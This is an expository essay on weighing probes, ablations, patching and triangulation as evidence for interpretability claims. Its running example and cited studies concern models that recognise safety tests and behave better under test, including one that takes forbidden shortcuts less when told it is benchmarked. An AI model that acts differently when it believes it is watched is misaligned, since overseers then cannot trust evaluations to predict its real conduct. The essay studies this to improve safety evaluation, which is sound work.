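# Combining correlational and interventional evidence in interpretability claims

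## The four kinds of evidence and the claims they are used to support

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. Its findings are usually claims about what parts of the model do, such as that one component copies names or that an internal direction makes the model refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually support such a claim with several kinds of evidence, since one experiment seldom settles it. They may find that an internal signal appears along with the behaviour, that the two change together when conditions change, that damaging the signal damages the behaviour, and that the claim fits how the model is built. Each of these findings can hold even when the claim is false, and the field has no agreed way of weighing them together. This matters in practice because AI developers now draw on internal evidence when they judge whether a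 model is safe to release.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Most of the computation happens in attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at a single position. A list of activations defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, work from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in this space.

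A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "this prompt is in French", from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions called features. It approximates each activation x as a sum of a few of them: x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and activity, and the activity penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the part of the model that carries out a particular task.

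Other tools change the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, turning h into h + αd. Ablation removes or neutralises a component and measures how the behaviour changes. For an attention head, this can mean setting its output to zero. For a unit-length direction d, it means subtracting the part of the activation along d, which leaves h − (h·d)d.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a second, "corrupted" prompt names the Colosseum instead. A researcher copies one component's activation from the first run into the second and checks how far the answer moves back towards Paris. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score as the value of an output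 measure after the patch minus its value before. Researchers usually take a large difference as a sign that the component contributes to the behaviour.

### The four kinds of evidence

The labels for the four kinds come from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Their candidate was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". The researchers investigated whether such heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models.

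Co-occurrence means that an internal signal and a behaviour or concept appear together, with nothing altered inside the model. The standard case is a successful probe, where the signal and the concept appear together across inputs. Olsson and colleagues instead looked across stages of training. In-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. The pattern held in dozens of models. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump.

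Co-perturbation is not a settled term in interpretability. Olsson and colleagues used it for a change of architecture, but more broadly it means that an internal signal and a behaviour shift together when someone disturbs something else, such as the prompt, the training or another component. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that attention heads match against to determine where to attend. Olsson and colleagues modified models to use a "smeared key", which blends each token's key with the key of the token before it and so allows a single layer to form an induction head. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

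Co-perturbation lies between a correlation and an experiment. The researchers intervened on the keys, so the result is experimental evidence about what smeared keys do. But they did not directly manipulate the induction heads. The new keys might have improved in-context learning by another route while also causing induction heads to form, and the two would then change together even if neither affected the other. Co-perturbation still adds something to co-occurrence because it tests a prediction that could have failed. If the one-layer models had formed induction heads without getting better at using context, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

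In ablation, steering and activation patching, the researcher alters the component that the claim is about. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, but they had no ablations for their full-scale models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later partly filled that gap in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, even a minimal ablation of induction heads cut performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%.

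An ablation needs a matched control, a comparison that keeps everything the same except the feature the claim is about. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head and, in a separate run, the same number of randomly chosen other heads. Zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a sequence-prediction task, while zeroing the random heads had little effect. This control matches the number of heads removed but not how much each head matters to the model in general, so it leaves some doubt about why the induction heads mattered more.

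Mechanistic plausibility is the degree to which a proposed step-by-step account fits what is known about the model's weights, architecture and task. The account of induction heads fits very well for a two-layer attention-only model. One head copies information about the previous token into each position, a later head matches the current token against that information, and the weights contain the terms this would require. One can infer from this account, without running the model, that such heads should help with repeated text. One cannot infer how much of in-context learning they explain, although Olsson and colleagues could find no real alternative in so small a model. For large models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues could not determine the mechanism from the weights and relied partly on analogy with the small models.

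### Five claims of rising strength

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something and the claim that they contribute the majority, and the grades differ. This should be standard practice, since much confusion comes from proving a modest claim and stating a bolder one. Five claims are worth distinguishing.

| Claim | Co-occurrence | Co-perturbation | Ablation, patching, steering | Mechanistic plausibility |
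|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Can establish it, given new inputs and controls | Checks that the signal follows the concept | Not needed | Adds little |
| The component matters | Suggestive | Suggestive | Direct test | Supporting |
| The model uses the information | Shows only that it is available | Suggestive | Direct test, if the control removes the information and keeps the rest | Strong if the weights show a later part reading it |
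| The component has a stated role | Shows where to look | Suggestive | Needs tests of the role itself, in new contexts | Needed to say what the role is |
| This is the mechanism, and no other account fits | Little | Little | Needs tests of the rival accounts | Needed, with a case against the rivals |

A probe can show that information is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, and uses refusal as an example. If a probe on some layer predicts whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The probe doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something that affects both this layer's activations and the refusal.

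Ablation supports the second claim, that the component matters. It does not show what information the component carries. A head that the model needs to produce fluent text of any kind will also look important for the behaviour under study.

The third claim is about what the signal contains. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The study also tested whether the cue fed into the model's later explanation of its answer. In one model, a direction recovered the cue's identity almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and editing along it produced the largest effect in the study, well above that of a random direction with matched geometry. A direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled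 cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the cue had named, even though the first two results would normally be accepted as success.

A role claim is a claim about what a component does or carries, such as "this head selects addition". *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a case where the evidence for a role claim looked strong but a transfer test did not support it. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads damaged clock-time arithmetic by 1.875 nats and no other task by more than 0.486. Task information was readable from the heads, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. However,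 a control activation from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head mattered and carried some information, but the experiment gave no reason to identify that information as addition.

The last claim, "this is the mechanism", is the hardest to support because it also rules out accounts nobody has tested. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for the set of hypotheses that a given body of evidence cannot distinguish, and the claim amounts to saying that only one hypothesis is left in that set. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found both partly correct. Claims at this level also depend on identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a result to establish the causal claim drawn from it. For activation patching,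 *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions including that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate dormant pathways.

### What makes a line of evidence weak

A line of evidence is a body of results from one kind of method, with its own ways of going wrong. Whether it is weak depends on the claim. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They count correct predictions on unseen examples as moderate evidence for a feature's description. For a mechanistic role, they count features merely activating together as weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate. For anything stronger, they require tests of alternative pathways, among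 other things.

Some evidence is weak because the effect or the sample is small. Quirke found a subspace that, when injected, raised the log-probability of the expected answer by 0.222, but the model's preferred answer never changed on the hard items. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 training snapshots for their large models, and with so few points two changes can more easily appear to coincide. Other results depend on the experimenter's settings. Every intervention requires choosing what to corrupt, what to replace it with and what to measure, which is why *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, treats any single type of intervention as weak evidence. Lan and colleagues point out that switching the measure from logits (the model's raw scores) to probabilities can change how components rank in apparent importance.

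Testing more inputs and a wider range of settings will fix much of this, but it won't rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same result. Olsson and colleagues raise one against their own co-occurrence evidence. The window in training may be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. A thousand more snapshots would fit that explanation just as well. Poor controls leave the same problem, because a control is useful only if some rival explanation predicts a different result for it.

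### A running example: the direction for "I am being tested"

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that rarely cheats, deceives its users or works around restrictions in safety tests. The developer's interpretability team has found a direction in the middle layers and claims that it represents that the model is being tested, and that it causes the model's good conduct in tests. The example and its figures are hypothetical.

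The team has all four kinds of evidence. A probe along the direction separates test prompts from ordinary use. When the team rewrites the tests to look more like real work, activity along the direction and good behaviour both decrease. When they ablate the direction, misconduct in the tests rises from 2% to 10% of runs. The team also has a plausible explanation, which is that training rewarded good behaviour mostly in settings that resembled tests, so the model learned to associate the two.

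Real findings resemble each part of this, and the probing result has the best support. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported internal representations that distinguish tests from deployment, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extended the search to 35 open models. Its best probe reached an AUROC of 0.86, meaning it ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt 86% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found scores above 0.7 in all six models examined, but also found that the internal representation did not reliably predict whether a model would mention being tested or how strongly its outputs would reflect it.

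Evidence about behaviour is more mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, and the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change when they told an agent it was being evaluated, but naming the test's objective raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether they named the right one. Both experiments changed the prompt and measured behaviour but not an internal signal, so each supplies half of a co-perturbation result. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable production use, so models putting on good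 behaviour for tests is only one of several possibilities.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a direct intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering against features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more.

Safety tests are useful because a model's behaviour in them indicates how it will behave in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that a model could break this link by recognising tests and behaving differently in them. If the developer accepts the claim, the 2% figure will no longer reassure it. It will probably hold the release, retrain the model, and treat the 10% measured under ablation as the better estimate of how the model behaves with real users. If the developer rejects the claim, the original results stand and the model ships.

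Evidence only that the model contains the information would justify more testing and little else. Treating the 10% as a forecast of misconduct in deployment requires the role claim that the direction carries recognition of tests and nothing else that affects conduct. If the direction also carries general caution, ablating it produces misconduct that users would not encounter, and the developer holds back a model that was fine. If the model has a second way of recognising tests, however, it may still behave well during tests after the ablation, and the true rate in deployment could be far above 10%.

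The direction might instead represent high stakes, since test scenarios tend to have higher stakes than everyday requests. A probe for high stakes would also separate tests from ordinary use. Rewriting the tests as routine work would weaken the signal and make the model behave less carefully, and removing the direction would make it behave carelessly. The training-based explanation would need only small changes. This is a shared bias, a single fault that can make several lines of evidence support a false claim.

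## The case for ranking interventions above correlations and stating assumptions

All the team's results on the direction for "I am being tested" could also be explained by the direction representing high stakes. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, would say that this problem was foreseeable. They rank evidence and claims, and hold that no amount of lower-ranked evidence supports a higher-ranked claim. Even evidence of the right rank supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which the researcher should state.

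### Why more observations do not help

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. An associational question asks what seeing X tells us about Y, written P(y∣x). An interventional question asks what happens to Y if someone sets X to a value, written P(y∣do(x)). A counterfactual question asks what Y would have been if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. Pearl is explicit that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, however large the dataset is.

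Suppose a signal X inside a model is on for half of all prompts, and the model behaves carefully (Y = 1) exactly when the signal is on. The signal might cause the careful behavior (Y := X), or the stakes of the prompt, Z, might cause both (X := Z and Y := Z). A researcher who only observes the model will record the same data in either case, however many prompts she uses. If she forces the signal off, careful behavior disappears in the first case but persists on half of the prompts in the second, so the intervention distinguishes the two.

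The same problem arises well beyond toy examples. A structural causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable's value from the others. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all such models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) adds that without assumptions, observational data never determine all the interventional facts. So finding that a probe for test recognition works on 35 models instead of one makes the correlation much more secure, but it doesn't bring the developer any closer to knowing what the direction does.

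The step from the second level to the third is less clear-cut for neural networks than for people. A drug that affects nobody and a drug that helps some patients while harming equally many can produce identical averages in a trial, and doctors cannot go back and see how the same patient would have done without the drug. An interpretability researcher, however, can rerun the same prompt with a component removed. Ibeling and Icard note that in a fully deterministic system the third level collapses into the second. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that in language models all three kinds of distribution take the same form, at least when one conditions only on the root variable, though they still mean different things.

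Joshi and colleagues still keep the third level, counterfactuals, because a counterfactual requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed while the component changes. The network's own computation arguably supplies such a model for a raw activation, but nobody has one for a human concept such as "recognises a test", and most claims that matter for safety use such concepts.

### What each rung licenses about refusal

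Joshi and colleagues apply all three levels, which they call rungs, to refusal. Here h is the activation at some layer, y is whether the model refuses, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | A positive result licenses | It does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict refusal, so that p(y∣h) ≠ p(y)? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | "This layer represents refusal" or "computes refusal" |
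| Intervention | Does setting h to a chosen value change the refusal rate, so that p(y∣do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions" | "This is the refusal mechanism", or "this will hold for new jailbreaks" |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change to h would have produced a refusal? | "In this run, that change would have produced a refusal" | The same statement about other prompts |

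Most of the field's best evidence is interventional, which ranks above correlational evidence but below counterfactual evidence. A patching experiment shows that changing a set of components is enough to shift the output on average, but not that the behaviour needs those components.

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed perfectly. For a probe, it is how well the activations predict a label, and for an ablation, it is the change in behaviour when the component is removed. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class of indistinguishable hypotheses if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then identifies the class that contains the true hypothesis, but not which member of the class is true. In the toy example, observation alone leaves both hypotheses in one class. Forcing the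 signal off separates them, because the rate of careful conduct is then 0 under one hypothesis and one half under the other.

What researchers can identify therefore depends on what they can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. On this account, a claim can fail because its evidence is on too low a rung, or because the evidence, like the developer's ablation, is on the right rung but still fits several hypotheses.

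### How often wording outruns evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often published claims go beyond what their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and gave each one rung for its method and another for its wording. For wording, "correlates with" counted as the first rung, "mediates" as the second, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the third. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation with human oversight, and the team checked 43 of the claims against the original papers.

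Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded at a higher rung than their method (95% interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as the discovery of a mechanism. About 12% of all claims were two rungs too high, typically a probe result described as "the model encodes X". The rate was almost the same in abstracts and main texts, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

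The estimate is uncertain. Seven language models reclassified all the claims, and their agreement on the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues give 47% to 54% as the robust range, but that reflects one change in the coding rules. The rate ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models, which is a better guide to the uncertainty. The coding also treats "encodes" as a third-rung word, while the paper's own checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association. If the researchers use the word both ways, many of the two-rung gaps may be a matter of convention.

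Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They coded hedged claims at full strength to learn what a hurried reader might take away. That is still useful to know when deciding whether to release a model, because readers of safety reports are often hurried and seldom know the field's conventions.

### "Validation is not identification"

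On this view, researchers should state their assumptions as well as match the rung. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". Researchers usually report a score, such as how much of the behaviour a patch restores. This score measures what happened under the intervention. Inferring the mechanism from it requires further assumptions, which a high score doesn't test.

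Lin and Liu list the assumptions for four families of methods. One of these, causal abstraction, starts from a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. It pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's activations, then checks whether swapping values between inputs has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

| Method | Score usually reported | Assumptions behind the causal claim |
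|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The patched components cover every causal pathway; the patch wakes no dormant pathway; the output measure captures the property of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is turned up | The dictionary recovers the model's own features and not an arbitrary rotation of them; features do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing |
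| Causal abstraction | Match between network and algorithm under swaps | The correspondence survives intervention; the search found a real correspondence and not a statistical artefact |
| Probing with ablation | Damage done by the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the damage reflects the concept and nothing else |

Some of these assumptions have already failed. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who moved features from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger autoencoder were missing from the smaller one, and many of the larger one's features broke down into combinations of others. Both results are evidence against the idea that a dictionary recovers a single natural set of features. For patching, the known failure is an illusion in which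 patching a subspace changes the model's behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers from the four families to see whether they stated such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions; six discussed them partially and four not at all. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it. Five, including the study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, offered a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. The only two papers that fully distinguished them had set out to criticise the scores. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts illustrate the practice but cannot measure how common it is.

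In a second audit, two independent coders assessed 30 papers. Again they found no paper with a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 papers was almost guaranteed and adds little to the earlier finding of none in ten. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement).

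The case for disclosure does not depend on the counts, though, and Lin and Liu say as much. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where authors still argue about identification but are expected to put their assumptions on the table. Their norm has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim.
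3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, supply a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The fourth item would matter most for the developer. The team would have to write down that its reading assumes the direction tracks tests rather than stakes, and that the reading would be weakened if the direction stayed inactive on obvious but trivial tests. It would then be hard for the team to avoid running the experiment, which takes little effort.

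Some assumptions cannot be tested. Ibeling and Icard prove that no hypothesis strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments, so researchers have to rely on background knowledge at some point. Lin and Liu expect the objection that disclosure sections will become boilerplate. Their answer, that reviewers should be told to look for substance, is not very reassuring.

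### A strong correlation with a weak effect

Ranking interventions above correlations matters in practice only if strong correlations sometimes go with weak effects. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examines this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 and picked out the ten features that responded most selectively to a particular name as the indirect object.

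Each feature's selectivity was its average activation when its name was the right answer, divided by its average activation when the same name was the distractor. Its causal effect was how much ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right answer. The two were negatively correlated (r = −0.56). The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity of 321 to 1 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the feature for "Jane" had a selectivity of 19 to 1 and an effect of 1.16 logits.

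Ten features provide only weak evidence for this negative correlation. The 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.10, so it includes zero. The result also depends entirely on three features with extreme ratios; among the other seven, the correlation is about +0.49. We can fairly conclude that selectivity was a poor guide to causal effect in this model, but not that selective features tend to matter less.

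Two other results from the study support the same conclusion more directly. When Munigety reworded the prompts, all ten features still fired strongly and still perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts without the name, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. So a correlation can stay perfect while the effect it supposedly indicates drops by about half. In the second result, ablating the fifteen most selective features together left the model right on 98% of prompts. The study covers one small model and one task, but a developer who ranked features by how cleanly they fire would have had no warning of either result.

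### When interventions identify nothing unique

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that interventions should rank above correlations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly with everything else removed, and each allowed an average of about 536 different interpretations of what its neurons compute. They then searched the network for places that matched either of two different XOR algorithms when internal values were swapped. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

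The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, which gives some hope for large models, but only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may mislead here, but say that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at scale should show why.

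*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, language models with random weights had a 100% match with an algorithm for indirect object identification, though they cannot do the task. Steering has a similar weakness, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions produce equivalent behaviour.

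Interventions can also miss real causes. If two components each suffice for a behaviour, removing only one doesn't change the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that standard methods systematically overlook such cases, though a probe might well find both components.

Defenders of the causal view can reasonably reply that they never promised a unique explanation. For Joshi and colleagues, evidence identifies an equivalence class, and researchers should say which class it is and whether it is narrow enough for their purpose. Editing a single fact requires a narrower class than steering a broad behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that interpretations must differ when they describe a circuit at different levels of detail. This partly explains why there are multiple interpretations, but it does not explain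 the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues held the level of description fixed and counted only explanations that conflict.

Sutter and colleagues point out that the match with random networks does not arise if the map must be linear. But a researcher who requires a linear map is assuming that the model encodes information linearly, and there is growing evidence that models do not always do so. This supports requiring researchers to state their assumptions, and it weakens the case for trusting a result just because it comes from an intervention.

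Disagreement between the surviving hypotheses matters to a practical decision only if it concerns something the decision depends on. For the developer it does, because the tests reading and the stakes reading imply different forecasts of behaviour in deployment. Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic standard, which asks only that an explanation predict and control behaviour. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the cases one has tried is informative about new cases only if it rules out explanations that would fail there, so the pragmatic standard still depends on identification.

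### Whether a strict ranking wastes evidence

The other main objection to ranking evidence is that it encourages people to disregard everything but the highest-ranked kind they can get. Probes take little compute and can be run on thousands of inputs, while ablations take a lot of compute and sometimes break the model in ways unrelated to the claim, so a careful observational study may well be better evidence than a careless ablation.

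Pearl would agree that observations are worth using. His method takes in assumptions along with data, and with the right assumptions observational data can answer an interventional question. If Z is the only common cause of X and Y, and Y does not influence X, then

P(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P(y∣x, z)P(z).

In the running example, the team would compare prompts with the direction active and inactive at the same level of stakes, then average the results across levels, weighting each level by how common it is. This works if the direction still varies at each level and stakes are the only common cause. Pearl acknowledges that in this simple case the data cannot confirm that stakes are the only common cause, so the estimate depends on that assumption. The method can also combine observational and experimental data. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work.

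These replies justify using observational evidence when someone can write down a credible causal model. They help less in the usual situation in interpretability, where a team has a good probe, a rough ablation and a plausible story, but no single assumption that it would defend. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an unnamed paper whose wording went beyond its method by up to two rungs. They still regard its findings as well supported, because several methods converged, the setting was mathematically constrained and the account made specific predictions that could have failed. Their three rungs don't account for any of those reasons. Epidemiologists have long argued over much the same gap in formal methods. The ladder is good for catching claims that the evidence cannot support even in principle, but it gives no way to work out how much more confident a team should be when several imperfect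 results agree.

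## The case for triangulation

Epidemiologists often have to judge whether something causes a disease from several imperfect studies, because the decisive experiment would be unethical or take decades. Many now use triangulation, which *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines as strengthening a causal inference by combining approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. When studies prone to different biases agree, a real effect is usually the best explanation.

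Unlike triangulation, replication and meta-analysis combine studies of the same design, which reduces random error but doesn't remove the design's biases. Lawlor and colleagues don't average their results, because averaging studies chosen for their different biases would make little sense. They draw a qualitative conclusion about whether the effect exists and in which direction, and leave open how much agreement between studies should increase confidence.

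### The five criteria

Lawlor and colleagues set five minimum criteria:

1. Researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, with different and unrelated main sources of bias.
2. The approaches address the same underlying causal question.
3. The comparison takes account of the length and timing of exposure in each approach.
4. Researchers state the main sources of bias in each approach.
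5. They state the expected direction of each bias where they can, and ideally include approaches with biases in opposite directions.

A "source" of bias here means the process that produces it, so biases with the same textbook name can have different sources. For example, confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, can distort a cohort study, a randomised trial or a genetic study. In the cohort study it usually comes from habits and circumstances that nobody measured well, in the trial from people tampering with the randomisation, and in the genetic study from differences in ancestry. These processes are largely unrelated, so confounding is unlikely to lead all three studies to the same wrong answer.

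### Why opposed biases are worth more

Simple algebra explains the last criterion. Let τ be the true effect and let each approach give an estimate eᵢ = τ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is its bias and random error is small enough to ignore. If b₁ and b₂ are both positive, the estimates can both be positive when τ = 0, even if the biases are unrelated. The estimates would match in size only by coincidence, but they can match in direction without one, and researchers usually compare only direction.

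If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, then e₂ < τ < e₁, so the true effect lies between the two estimates. If e₂, the estimate biased downwards, is positive, then the true effect is positive too, and e₁ is an upper limit on its size. This holds only if the directions of bias have been judged correctly.

In cancer research, for example, patients with bowel cancer may over-report an exposure with a bad reputation, so comparing them with the general population tends to exaggerate the risk. Comparing them with patients who have other cancers reduces that problem, but understates the risk if the exposure also causes those cancers. Neither bias easily explains an association that appears in both comparisons.

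The same reasoning can undermine a claim. In Britain, breastfed children have a lower body mass index on average, but affluent and educated mothers there are more likely to breastfeed. Lawlor and colleagues report no such association in a set of low- and middle-income countries where that social pattern is absent or reversed. They also cite a trial that randomised 17,046 women in Belarus to breastfeeding promotion or usual care. The promotion changed feeding practices markedly but had no effect on the children's body mass index at six or eleven. The null result is more convincing because the most likely bias was in the other direction: the promotion might have encouraged healthier habits generally, which would have exaggerated the benefit of breastfeeding.

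Lawlor and colleagues then added reports of pigeons getting into the home as a negative control, an outcome that breastfeeding could not plausibly affect. Breastfeeding was associated with fewer of these reports about as strongly as with less obesity, which suggests that differences between families could produce an association of that size on their own.

### Methods that look different but share a bias

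Researchers can adjust for confounders with methods such as regression, stratification, propensity scores and inverse probability weighting. Lawlor and colleagues do not count running several of these methods on one dataset as triangulation. The methods make different statistical assumptions, but the same unmeasured confounders and measurement errors affect them all, so if their results agree, the shared result is probably still confounded. Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, similarly distinguish statistical adjustment, which requires researchers to know what to measure and to measure it well, from study designs that avoid this requirement.

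Two approaches can share a dataset and still count as separate if they would fail for different reasons. A genetic analysis and a negative control that use the same cohort could be an example.

The developer's team could fit a probe for test recognition, subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on test prompts, and look for a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active only on the tests. If the test prompts all have higher stakes than the ordinary ones, the three methods may well agree on a direction that represents stakes rather than test recognition.

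Different study designs can share a bias. To find out whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can run a trial of statins, which lower LDL. They can also use Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who inherited different genetic variants affecting LDL, on the grounds that inheritance is largely unrelated to lifestyle. Both methods assume that the drug or the variant affects heart disease only through LDL.

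If the genetic study uses variants in HMGCR, the gene for the enzyme that statins inhibit, both studies intervene on the same biological pathway. There is some evidence that statins also change other lipids and fatty acids. If those changes affect heart disease independently of LDL, both studies' estimates of LDL's effect will wrongly include that contribution. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore not triangulate these two studies, but they would accept a genetic study using variants that act on LDL through a different pathway.

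Ablating a direction and steering along it both act on the same direction, so if it carries general caution as well as test recognition, both experiments will lead the team to attribute the effects of caution to test recognition. Finding that ablation makes the model behave worse and steering makes it behave better does little to rule out this error.

### Blood pressure and heart disease

Lawlor and colleagues' first worked example is whether lower systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, reduces the risk of coronary heart disease. Ference and colleagues had already compared three approaches without calling it triangulation. The effect sizes in the last column are approximate and come from *Association between systolic blood pressure and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol* (Wang, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), which reports them for trials and earlier genetic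 studies.

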